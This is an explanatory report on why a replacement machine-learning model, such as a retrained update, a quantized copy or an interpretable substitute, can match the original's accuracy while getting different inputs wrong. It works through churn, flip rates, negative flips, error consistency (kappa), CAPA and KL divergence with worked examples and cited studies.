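# Equal accuracy, different errors: when a replacement model disagrees with the original on individual inputs

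## Replacing one model with another, and what accuracy reports

Model replacement means substituting one machine-learning model for another that does the same job. A bank might retrain its credit model on last year's loans, a company might shrink a language model to run on cheaper hardware, or a hospital might consider replacing a neural network with a short list of rules so that its doctors can read the model. Whoever decides whether to make the switch usually compares the two models' accuracy on the same test questions. If the new model gets as many right, switching seems to have no downside.

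Two models with equal accuracy can fail on different inputs, so switching from one to the other can give some people a wrong answer where they used to get a correct one. Whether equal accuracy is enough to justify switching depends on how often such models disagree, why they disagree, and what the new model is for. Here, the *original* is the model now in use or under study, and the *replacement* is the model proposed to take its place.

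### Classifiers, labels and accuracy

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the language of a sentence or the species of a tree. An input's label is its correct class. People assign some labels by hand, and others come from events, such as a borrower repaying a loan or defaulting. Developers keep some labelled inputs, called the test set, out of training. Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model's answer matches the label. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a model with 40 correct predictions and 10 incorrect ones has an accuracy of 80%.

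A classifier usually computes scores before it assigns a class. With two classes, it needs only one score, between 0 and 1, and a person picks the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the classifier marks an email that scores 0.9 as spam and leaves one that scores 0.7 in the inbox. With more classes, it picks the class with the highest score. Accuracy ignores the scores, so a class chosen by a narrow margin counts the same as one chosen by a wide margin.

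A neural network computes its scores using millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To set them, a training program feeds the network a batch of labelled examples, measures how far the predictions are from the labels, changes each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The measure of error is called the loss. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that a loss of this kind depends only on the label and the confidence of the model being trained, not on the earlier version of the model. Ordinary training therefore pulls a new model towards the old one's answers only to the extent that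 both learn from similar data.

A model's final weights also depend on chance, because the weights start from random values and the program usually shuffles the examples. The computer generates these random choices from a number called the random seed. Changing the seed generally leads to different final weights, even with the same data and code.

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, and it acts as a classifier when given a multiple-choice question. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) uses a prompt that lists four options under the letters A to D, and takes the model's raw score for each letter at the point where the answer should come. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, raw scores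 of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become roughly 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%, so the answer is A.

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes another format, in which the model never sees the list of options. The evaluator adds up the log-probabilities of the words in each answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. Because every additional word lowers the sum, the evaluator often divides it by the answer's length before comparing. Both formats score each question as 0 or 1, so accuracy doesn't change if the model's probability for the correct option rises from 10% to 40% while another option is still at 45%.

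Longer answers are also scored as zero or one. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) grade the answer to a mathematics problem by its final number and a program by whether it passes a set of tests.

### Three kinds of replacement

The most familiar replacement is a retrained or updated version of the original model. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) lists extra training on new data and added input features among the usual reasons for an update. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) describes the process as a series of launches, in which each candidate model brings some improvements and some changes that improve nothing. Language models go through the same cycle, and Sheng and Lu observe that developers and users judge each release almost entirely by average accuracy.

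A compressed copy is a smaller version of an existing model. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026), a model with 27 billion weights shrinks from 54 gigabytes to under 17 in a 4-bit format. Pruning removes weights, or larger parts of the network, that seem to contribute little. The claim is that the copy is the same as the original for practical purposes, and according to *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), the most common way to support it is to show that accuracy on standard benchmarks has barely changed.

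Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims of equivalence from method papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalence, and none released the item-by-item answers for the tasks used to support the claim. Singh concluded that an outsider could not check the claims, not that they were false. Rankings of compression methods can also depend on chance. Some methods need a small sample of text for tuning, and when Singh changed only the random draw of that sample, the ranking of two popular methods reversed in 5 of 8 comparisons.

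The third kind of replacement is an interpretable model that stands in for a neural network, such as a small decision tree, a points-based scorecard, or a list of if-then rules. It is attractive because a person can follow how it gets from input to answer. A developer can train it either on the correct labels or on the original's outputs. The second approach resembles distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the probabilities of a large one. According to Bansal and colleagues, a drawback of imitation is that it pushes the new model to copy the old one's mistakes as well as its successes. That is a drawback for an update, but when the new model is meant to explain the original, the mistakes are part of what it needs to explain.

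### The four cells behind a comparison

Take any test set and run both models on it. Each input falls into one of four cells.

| | Replacement right | Replacement wrong | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | both right | only the original right | original's correct answers |
| **Original wrong** | only the replacement right | both wrong | original's errors |
| **Column total** | replacement's correct answers | replacement's errors | all inputs |

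The two accuracies come from the totals at the edges. The original's accuracy is "both right" plus "only the original right", divided by the number of inputs, and the replacement's is "both right" plus "only the replacement right", divided by the same number. Subtract one from the other and "both right" drops out:

difference in accuracy = (only the original right − only the replacement right) ÷ all inputs

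*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) builds a statistical test on the fact that only the two cells where one model succeeds and the other fails affect whether the accuracies differ. The paper traces this fact to the psychologist Quinn McNemar's 1947 work. The same formula shows that equal accuracy means only that those two cells hold the same number of inputs, which could be zero or large.

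Ten inputs are enough to see it. Suppose the original answers inputs 1 to 8 correctly and gets 9 and 10 wrong, while the replacement gets 1 and 2 wrong and answers 3 to 10 correctly. Each scores 8 out of 10, and they have no error in common. On four inputs of the ten, one model is right and the other wrong. Other replacements with exactly the same score would look very different beside this original:

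| Inputs the replacement gets wrong | Both right | Only the original right | Only the replacement right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 10 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The two accuracies, 80% and 80%, are not enough to tell which row applies. Even in the first row, the models may disagree if the task has more than two classes, because they can give different wrong answers to inputs 9 and 10. The table lists those inputs under "both wrong" whether or not the wrong answers match.

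Accuracy does limit how often two models can disagree. Cormier and colleagues give the example of two-class models with accuracies of 90% and 91%. At best, the second model keeps every correct answer of the first and corrects its errors on 1% of the inputs, so the two differ on 1%. At worst, their errors do not overlap, and they differ on 19%. The disagreement can fall anywhere in this range, which narrows as both models become more accurate.

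Real comparisons seldom reach the worst case, but they are often far from the best one. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compares several compressed versions of one language model on 67 tests of tool use in Polish. The 5-bit version passed 35 tests and the 4-bit version passed 34. Both versions passed 28 tests and both failed 26. The 5-bit version alone passed 7 and the 4-bit version alone passed 6, so the outcome differed on 13 of the 67 tests, nearly a fifth. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons of this sort from public evaluation records. In 145 of them the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its original, but in 128 of those 145 the two models got different items right. Large test sets do not prevent this. Blagojevich and Sunderland report a 4-bit model that made 436 new errors, although its number of correct answers changed by only six.

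### Who notices the difference

Users notice when a query that used to work stops working. In one example from Sheng and Lu, an older version of the language model Qwen correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the updated version answered "howler monkey". The new version may well be better on average, but that doesn't help a person who relied on the correct answer. Similarly, a bank that updates its lending model could deny a loan it would have granted before.

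A replacement model can cause harm beyond a single wrong answer, because people learn where the original is reliable. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a model with 98% accuracy that makes errors on elderly patients. She has no way of knowing this, so she keeps trusting the predictions for those patients.

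Researchers tested the idea with paid online workers in a game. An AI adviser that was right 80% of the time recommended whether to classify an object as defective. A worker could accept the advice, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer independently for no gain. Accepting everything earned nothing on average, so to make money, workers had to learn which objects the adviser got wrong. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers switched some workers to an adviser that was right 85% of the time. When the better adviser made new errors, those workers did worse than workers who had kept the old one, because they had to relearn when to trust it. The game is artificial, but it may understate the problem, because workers learned the result of every decision at once, while a doctor waits weeks to find out whether a patient comes back.

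Engineers meet this problem in software that uses the model's output. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), drawing on years of running machine learning systems at Google, describe in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* how a threshold set by hand for the old model may no longer be valid for the new one. If a new spam filter separates spam from other mail just as well but gives lower scores throughout, a rule that deletes everything above 0.8 will start to let spam through. Other teams may also be using the output without having told the model's owners. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes an update to the way a model splits text into units, after which a downstream system silently misjudges sentiment and alters business reports. Sculley and colleagues add that even correcting a model's scores can do damage, because the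 systems that depend on them have probably adjusted to any long-standing error.

The problem is harder for a researcher to notice because nothing breaks. She studies the replacement because it is readable or small enough to run on her own machines, but she wants to draw conclusions about the original. In the ten-input example, she would look for the cause of the failures on inputs 1 and 2, which the original gets right, and learn nothing about the original's failures on inputs 9 and 10. Even a replacement that got all ten inputs right would not help her understand those failures, because it would not share them.

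These people need different things from a replacement. Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should mimic its original, so evaluators should measure its distance from the original as well as its accuracy. They concede that accuracy alone might be enough where the task in use closely matches the benchmark. But an update has to disagree with the original somewhere to correct any errors, and Cormier and colleagues ask only that it avoid changes that are not improvements.

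## Counting the inputs on which two models differ

Churn is the share of inputs on which two models give different answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. Cormier and colleagues introduced the term for successive versions of a classifier. Churn can be measured without labels by running both models on the same inputs and counting the mismatches. Researchers who build interpretable substitutes usually report the share of inputs on which the two models agree, and call it fidelity.

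### The limits that accuracy sets

Knowing both accuracies narrows the range of possible churn. If the original has accuracy *a* and the replacement has a different accuracy *b*, one model must be right and the other wrong on at least |*a* − *b*| of the inputs. Churn equals this minimum when the more accurate model is right on every input the other gets right and the two give the same wrong answer wherever both fail.

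The maximum follows from the fact that two models always agree where both are right. The original is wrong on 1 − *a* of the inputs and the replacement on 1 − *b*. If their errors never overlap, they cover 2 − *a* − *b* of the inputs, and the models disagree on all of these and nowhere else. Churn also cannot exceed 100%, so:

|*a* − *b*| ≤ churn ≤ min(1, 2 − *a* − *b*)

Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on 0 to 20% of inputs. The maximum is 2% if both are 99% accurate and 80% if both are 60% accurate.

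The same reasoning limits how many correct answers a replacement preserves. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, a study of quantized language models, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) call the share of inputs that both models get right "correctness agreement". This share lies between max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and the smaller of the two accuracies, so two models at 60% are both right on between 20% and 60% of all inputs. A compressed copy that matches the original's 60% score could therefore have kept all of the original's correct answers or as few as a third of them.

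In a task with two classes, each input has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong must agree. Every disagreement is therefore a flip, an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The upper limit on disagreement becomes the smaller of *a* + *b* and 2 − *a* − *b*. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) derive the equivalent limits for agreement, which runs from |*a* + *b* − 1| to 1 − |*a* − *b*|.

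The two upper limits are the same whenever the accuracies add up to at least 100%, so the distinction matters only for weak models. Two models that each score 30% on four-choice questions could disagree on every question, since they can pick different wrong options. With the same scores on yes-or-no questions, they can disagree on at most 60%.

### How churn hides an improvement

In Cormier and colleagues' example, two-class models have 90% and 91% accuracy, and their churn can be anything from 1% to 19%. Churn adds to what a developer must pay to confirm that the second model is better. Labelling inputs is expensive, and inputs on which the models agree don't help show which is better. A common approach is to run both models on a very large unlabelled collection and pay people to label only the inputs on which they differ. Each label then shows which of the two models was right.

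If the new model were no better than the old one, each difference would be equally likely to be a win or a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The developer needs enough wins to make that explanation implausible. Cormier and colleagues calculated how many, using the usual standard that a fair coin should do as well less than 5% of the time:

| Differences labelled | Wins needed | Losses allowed | Win-loss ratio needed in the sample | True win-loss ratio that gives a 95% chance of passing |
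|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 9.00 | 26.20 |
| 100 | 59 | 41 | 1.44 | 1.97 |
| 1,000 | 527 | 473 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 5,083 | 4,917 | 1.03 | 1.07 |

Suppose the new model is one percentage point more accurate than the old one. If churn is 1%, the new model wins on every input where the two differ, and ten labels are enough to show that it is more accurate. If churn is 19%, it wins on 10% of all inputs and loses on 9%, so its chance of winning on a given difference is 10/19, or about 52.6%. That is so close to a fair coin that the paper puts the number of labels needed at almost 1,000, about a hundred times as many.

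Even that figure is optimistic, because the better model would win 526 of 1,000 differences on average and needs 527 to pass, so it would pass only about half the time. Its true win-loss ratio is 10 to 9, or 1.11, which falls between the values in the table's last column for 1,000 and 10,000 differences. By a standard approximation, a 95% chance of passing requires about 3,900 labels.

A fixed test set doesn't avoid the problem. Cormier and colleagues imagine a change to one input feature that affects 0.1% of predictions. A test set of 10,000 examples would then contain about ten differences, and nine of them would have to be wins for the improvement to be statistically significant.

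Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for how large a fixed test set must be. If *d* is the difference in accuracy and *f* is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right, the formula can take this form:

questions needed ≈ 7.85 × (*f* − *d*²) ÷ *d*²

The constant comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and asking for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Flips add noise to the measured gain in accuracy, so more flips mean that more questions are needed. For accuracies of 90% and 91%, the formula gives about 780 questions if the models differ on 1% of them and about 14,900 if they differ on 19%.

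On real leaderboards, a larger gap can take more questions to confirm than a smaller one. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions on academic subjects, the first and second differ by 1.18 points, and fewer than 2,400 questions would be enough to separate them. The fifth and sixth differ by 1.88 points, but separating them takes 5,786 questions because they answer less similar sets of questions correctly. Kotawala also compared five smaller models on four benchmarks and found that 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to confirm the observed gap. In the most extreme case, on Winogrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns, exactly one of the two models was right on 241 questions, but their scores differed by a single question. Confirming that gap would require a test 1,892 times as long.

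### One comparison of 1,000 questions

Several other measures describe the same kind of disagreement, and they are easiest to compare on one example. Suppose an original and a replacement answer 1,000 four-choice questions with these results:

| | Replacement right | Replacement wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| **Original wrong** | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

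Both models are 80% accurate, so judging by accuracy alone, churn could be anything from 0 to 40%. On 50 of the 140 questions that both models get wrong, they choose different wrong answers.

The flip rate is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right. Here it is 60 + 60 = 120 questions, or 12%. A correction counts the same as a new error, and the rate excludes the 50 questions on which one wrong answer replaced another.

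Churn includes those 50 questions, which brings it to 170, or 17%. It doesn't depend on which answers are correct, so a replacement that corrected 170 errors would have the same churn as one that introduced 170.

Many papers use "flip rate" for what this report calls churn, and confusing the two can distort figures calculated from them. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, trained the same image classifier twice from different random starting weights. Both versions scored 78.3% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. The paper halves this figure to estimate that switching from one version to the other would break 5.2% of the answers. Halving is correct if the 10.4% counts only flips between right and wrong, since equal accuracy means equal numbers of gains and losses. If it also includes changes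 from one wrong class to another, the estimate is too high. On the 1,000 questions above, half the churn is 8.5%, but the replacement breaks only 6% of the answers.

A broken answer is called a negative flip when the original model was right and the replacement is wrong. Papers divide the number of negative flips by one of two totals. Yan and colleagues divide by all inputs, which gives 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. Sheng and Lu, who study language-model updates, divide by the inputs that the original got right, which gives 60 out of 800, or 7.5%. The first rate is the chance that a random question goes from right to wrong, while the second is the chance that a correct answer someone could rely on becomes wrong.

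The second rate equals the first divided by the original's accuracy, so the gap between them grows as that accuracy falls. Sheng and Lu include GPQA, a set of very hard science questions on which their models score close to the 25% expected from guessing. For an original at that level, the second rate is about four times the first. Negative flip rates from two papers should therefore be compared only after checking which denominator each paper used.

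Neither version of the rate measures improvement. As Yan and colleagues point out, a developer can bring it to zero by copying the old model, which corrects none of the old model's errors. The rate over all inputs also cannot exceed the replacement's error rate, so a very accurate replacement will have a low rate even if nearly all its errors are new. Even a large gain in accuracy does not eliminate negative flips. When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the far more accurate ResNet-152, about 3% of the test images still went from right to wrong.

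Flips, negative flips and correctness agreement look like separate findings, but they carry the same information once both accuracies are known. The four cells must add up to the total number of questions, and the two accuracies fix two more sums, which leaves one number free. Anyone who has the accuracies and the flip rate can work out the rest:

negative flips over all inputs = (flip rate − gain in accuracy) ÷ 2

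Here the negative flip rate is (12% − 0) ÷ 2 = 6%. Churn also includes inputs that both models get wrong with different answers, and the four cells don't count these separately. With only two classes there are no such inputs, so a developer who knows both accuracies can work out the negative flips from churn on unlabelled inputs, provided the accuracies still hold for them.

### Correcting for agreement by chance

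In the example, the two models have the same outcome, both right or both wrong, on 88% of the questions. How high that is depends on their accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two observers who are each right 95% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, will have the same outcome on 90.5% of inputs. If each were right 71.9% of the time, they would match on only about 60%. A match of 88% would therefore be less than expected by chance at 95% accuracy, but far more than expected at 71.9%.

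Error consistency corrects for this. Geirhos and colleagues developed it to test whether image classifiers fail on the same pictures as people do. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960 for agreement between human raters, to the list of right and wrong outcomes. The calculation first finds the observed agreement, which is 0.88 here. It then finds the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies and unrelated errors:

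expected agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

Kappa is the part of the remaining room that the models fill:

kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.88 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.625

A value of 1 means that the two models succeed and fail on exactly the same inputs. A value of 0 means that their errors overlap as much as chance would produce, and a negative value means that they overlap less. (Rababah and colleagues also give the formula, but their printed version divides by 1 minus the *observed* agreement. On this table it would produce 1.67, which is impossible for kappa.)

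Kappa can also be calculated from flips. Two models with 80% accuracy and unrelated errors would flip on 32% of questions, and these two flip on 12%, so kappa is 1 − 12/32, or 0.625. Yan and colleagues make a similar correction for negative flips by dividing the negative flip rate by the rate expected from unrelated models. For this table, the relative negative flip rate is 0.06 ÷ (0.8 × 0.2), or 37.5%. When the two models are equally accurate, this relative rate always equals 1 minus kappa. Yan and colleagues trained two copies of a small image classifier separately and found a relative rate of 30.5%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70.

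Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more intuitive reading of kappa. They prove that if the second model copies the first one's outcome with a fixed probability, and otherwise succeeds or fails at random with the same accuracy, kappa equals the probability of copying. In the example, the replacement would copy the outcome on 625 questions and be independent on the other 375. Two independent models with 80% accuracy differ in outcome on 32% of questions, which gives the 120 flips in the table when applied to those 375.

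Geirhos and colleagues showed people and neural networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average kappa was 0.331 between pairs of people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Although CORnet-S is a network modelled on the primate visual system, it was no closer to people than ResNet-50 was. The two networks had a kappa of 0.711 with each other.

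Two pairs of models can have the same flip rate but very different kappas. Suppose two models are each 93% accurate and flip on 12% of inputs, the same share as in the example. Unrelated models at that accuracy would flip on 13%, so kappa is only about 0.08. These two models share few of their failures, while the pair in the example shares most of its failures. Switching models is equally disruptive for users in both cases because 12% of outcomes change, so the flip rate is the better measure of disruption. Kappa is more useful for judging whether the same inputs are difficult for both models.

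### Where kappa still depends on accuracy

Geirhos and colleagues say that kappa corrects for accuracy but still depends on it. The correction removes the overlap expected by chance, but the two models' accuracies limit the values kappa can take.

Kappa cannot reach 1 when two models differ in accuracy, and a low value may reflect only improvement. Suppose an original scores 80% and its update scores 95% while keeping every correct answer of the original, which is the best result for users at that accuracy. The models flip on 15% of inputs, all of them corrections, whereas unrelated models with these accuracies would flip on 23%. Kappa is therefore about 0.35, well below the 0.625 of the replacement that broke 60 correct answers.

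When two models have equal accuracy, kappa can be as high as 1, but its lowest possible value depends on that accuracy. Two models at 80% can have no errors in common and still both be right on 60% of inputs, so kappa cannot fall below −0.25. At 95%, the lowest possible value is about −0.05. Klein and colleagues write that every value from −1 to 1 is possible when the accuracies match, but this is true only when both models are at 50%.

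If both models get everything right, there are no errors to compare, and kappa is undefined because the expected agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. If exactly one model is perfect, kappa is 0 whatever the other one does. Klein and colleagues prove this and warn that it distorts estimates from small samples, where a good model may happen to make no errors.

Kappa is also unstable when accuracy is just short of perfect. Suppose two models each score 99% on 1,000 questions, so each makes ten errors. Kappa is 1 if they share all ten errors, about 0.5 if they share five, and slightly below 0 if they share none. Each additional shared error raises kappa by about 0.1, so a few mislabelled questions could change the conclusion.

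Klein and colleagues simulated how much kappa varies from sample to sample. When the true value was 0.5, the 95% confidence interval spanned about 0.2 even with 400 trials, and was wider for models close to perfect. They recommend at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%. The table of 1,000 questions meets these recommendations, and a standard formula gives an interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.69 around its kappa of 0.625. With 100 questions in the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.43 to 0.82.

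Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to a ranking of 52 image classifiers by their consistency with people, and every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. The broader finding still held: people are more consistent with each other than with any of the models. A developer choosing between replacements can't easily follow the advice on accuracy, because a model worth deploying may well score above 90%. Reporting the four cell counts alongside kappa at least lets readers see how few errors kappa is based on.

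### Wrong answers and probabilities

Kappa, like the flip rate, counts two different wrong answers as agreement. If two models fail on the same questions but never choose the same wrong option, their error consistency is still 1, the maximum. This matters for *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), which examines how similar the mistakes of different language models are. The paper proposes Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) as an alternative.

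CAPA has the same form as kappa but counts matching answers instead of matching outcomes. If each model gives only its chosen answer, the observed agreement in the example is 83%, which is 1 minus the churn. Two unrelated models would both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. When both were wrong, they would pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time. The expected agreement is therefore 0.64 + 0.04 ÷ 3, or about 0.653, and CAPA is about 0.51. This is lower than the kappa of 0.625 because CAPA counts the 50 questions with different wrong answers as disagreements.

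| Measure | Value in the example | Needs labels | Adjusts for accuracy | Counts different wrong answers as disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 12% | yes | no | no |
| Churn | 17% | no | no | yes |
| Negative flips, out of all inputs | 6% | yes | no | no |
| Negative flips, out of the original's correct answers | 7.5% | yes | no | no |
| Error consistency (kappa) | 0.625 | yes | yes, within limits | no |
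| CAPA, using chosen answers only | 0.51 | yes | yes | yes |

All the values in this table depend only on each model's first choice, and Goel and colleagues show why that can mislead. If one model gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, the models count as disagreeing even though their probabilities are nearly identical. If one gives 99% and 1% and the other gives 51% and 49%, they count as agreeing despite a large difference in confidence.

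The full version of CAPA uses the two models' probabilities to calculate, for each question, how likely they would be to give the same answer if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities. This suits a comparison between unrelated language models, but it is a poor test of a copy. If a model assigns 70% to the correct option and 10% to each of the other three on every question, its random draws would match those of an exact duplicate 52% of the time. CAPA expects the same agreement by chance, so the duplicate scores 0. To check how closely a replacement reproduces the original's probabilities, an evaluator needs a measure that is zero for identical distributions, such as KL divergence or total variation.

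## Why gains and losses cancel in compressed models

Dutta and colleagues found that compression breaks and corrects nearly equal numbers of answers, although we would expect it to break more because rounding a model's weights discards information. They applied six quantization methods to five chat models and tested the compressed models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy mostly stayed within 2 percentage points of the original model's, but the flip rate reached 13.6%.

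That highest figure comes from an 8-bit copy of Llama2-7b on MMLU, a test of four-choice questions on academic subjects, and this copy's score did fall by 2.4 points. Other copies changed many answers without lowering the score. On PIQA, a two-choice test of practical physical reasoning, a 4-bit copy of the same model had a flip rate of 6.1% but exactly the same accuracy as the original.

Gains and losses also nearly cancel on much larger tests. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares three language models with their 8-bit copies on 307,900 decisions. Depending on the model, between 948 and 1,240 answers changed from right to wrong and about as many changed from wrong to right, so accuracy moved by at most 0.018 points.

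On a four-choice question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer corrects it. A model that is mostly right also has more right answers to lose. Random changes should therefore lower the score noticeably.

### How a small shift changes an answer

Quantization shifts all of the scores a model computes, and whether an answer changes depends on its margin, the gap between the top two scores. If option A scores 2.0 and option B scores 1.6, B overtakes A only if it gains more than 0.4 on A. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for the first choice to stay first: every score moves by less than half the margin, here 0.2.

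Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, turn this into a probability. They treat the change in the margin as random noise that follows a bell curve centred on zero. If the margin is *m* and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

probability that the answer changes = Φ(−|*m*| ÷ σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An exact tie changes half the time. A margin of one σ gives a 16% chance of a change, two σ gives 2%, and three σ gives about 0.1%.

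Shewale and colleagues tested the formula on reward models, which score candidate answers so that another system can choose the better one. In every combination of model and 4-bit method, at least 89% of the changed decisions had a margin below two σ. The formula is less reliable at predicting how many decisions change. It overestimated the total in all 30 combinations, typically by 20% to 45%, but underestimated it for some chat models that the researchers used as judges. For one of these, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did.

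Centring the curve on zero assumes that compression favours neither direction. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tests this on two language models that fill in many words at once. Among choices with a margin below 0.1, 47% changed in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss.

### Where the gains come from

Wrong answers tend to have narrower margins than right ones. Dutta and colleagues measured the margin as the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. For Llama2-70b on MMLU, it averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A 4-bit copy accordingly changed 5.0% of the original's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

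The original's accuracy was 63.2%, so it would answer about 6,320 of 10,000 questions correctly and 3,680 incorrectly. The copy would change about 320 of the right answers and 490 of the wrong ones, or 810 in all. The table compares these changes with 810 changes to randomly chosen answers. All counts are rounded to the nearest ten.

| | Right answers broken | Wrong answers changed | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
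|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes strike at random, and each lands on any other option equally often | 510 | 300 | 100 | −4.1 points |
| Wrong answers change more often, but still land at random | 320 | 490 | 160 | −1.6 points |
| What happened | 320 | 490 | 240 | −0.8 points |

Narrow margins among the wrong answers account for most of the difference between the expected loss and the actual one. The rest arises because wrong answers that change become correct more often than chance would predict. Random choice among the other three options would correct a third of them, but the paper's accuracies and flip rates imply that about half became correct. When compression changes a narrow-margin answer, the new answer is usually the original model's close second choice, which is often correct when a fairly good model is wrong.

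If this explanation is right, more accurate models should turn a larger share of their changed wrong answers into right ones. The paper's figures for the same 4-bit method support this. About 43% of the changed wrong answers became right for Llama2-7b, which scores 47% on MMLU, and about 60% for Yi-34b, which scores 75%.

With only two options, any wrong answer that changes becomes right, so differences in margin are enough to make gains and losses cancel. Shewale and colleagues report a reward model that chose the better of two responses 88.4% of the time. Its 4-bit copy changed 60 of 2,985 decisions from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right. Those changes affected 2% of the original's right decisions and 17% of its wrong ones.

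Gains and losses can cancel even when the model doesn't choose from a list of answers. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems with numerical answers, an 8-bit copy of Cohere's Command R+ matched the original's accuracy of 69.5% but had a flip rate of 12.4%. The copy failed about 9% of the problems the original had solved, and solved about 20% of those the original had failed. Luck could hardly produce that many correct numbers, so the original must often have been close to solving those problems. Some of the flips may be noise of the kind that also appears when the same model is run twice.

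Gains and losses seldom cancel completely. All fifteen 4-bit copies that Dutta and colleagues tested on MMLU scored below their originals, by 0.1 to 2.1 points. The explanation depends on each question's margin, which is the correct option's score minus the best wrong option's score. The original is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. Close to zero, there are about as many positive margins as negative ones, so small shifts with no preferred direction turn about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. Further out, a model that is mostly right has more positive margins than negative ones, so larger shifts start to break more answers than they fix.

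One 4-bit format made 265 decisions worse and 101 better in a reward model with 0.6 billion weights, which lost 5.5 points. In an 8-billion-weight model from the same family, the same format made 23 decisions worse and 19 better, for a loss of 0.1 points. The larger model's scores for its options are further apart relative to the noise, so compression changes only its closest decisions.

### The same cancellation in perplexity

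Researchers often judge a compressed language model by its perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts a text. They take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each actual next token (a word or part of a word), average these logarithms over the text, reverse the sign and raise *e* to the result. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the actual next token a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2.

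Perplexity is based on the average log-probability a model gives to each token, so a gain on one token can offset a loss on another. Suppose the original gives two successive tokens probabilities of 50% and 50%, while the compressed copy gives them 80% and 31.25%. Both pairs multiply to 25%, so both models have a perplexity of 2 on these tokens. Dutta and colleagues compared Llama2-13b with quantized copies token by token and found that the changes in log-probability were spread roughly symmetrically around zero.

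The researchers also added random noise directly to the model's log-probabilities. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 at every noise level, but the share of tokens in the text that matched the model's first choice fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. This demonstration exaggerates the weakness of perplexity. The constant perplexity suggests that they did not rescale the noisy probabilities to add up to 1, as any real copy's do. With rescaling, even the mildest noise they tried would have raised perplexity to about 7.

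### Measuring the distance between two sets of probabilities

Total variation and KL divergence avoid the problem, because each compares the copy's probabilities with the original's at every position before any averaging. Neither can be negative, so a change in one place can't offset a change in another. If *p* is the original's probability for an option and *q* is the copy's, then

total variation = ½ × the sum of |*p* − *q*| over all options

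KL divergence = the sum of *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*) over all options

Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the original model's probability for each option.

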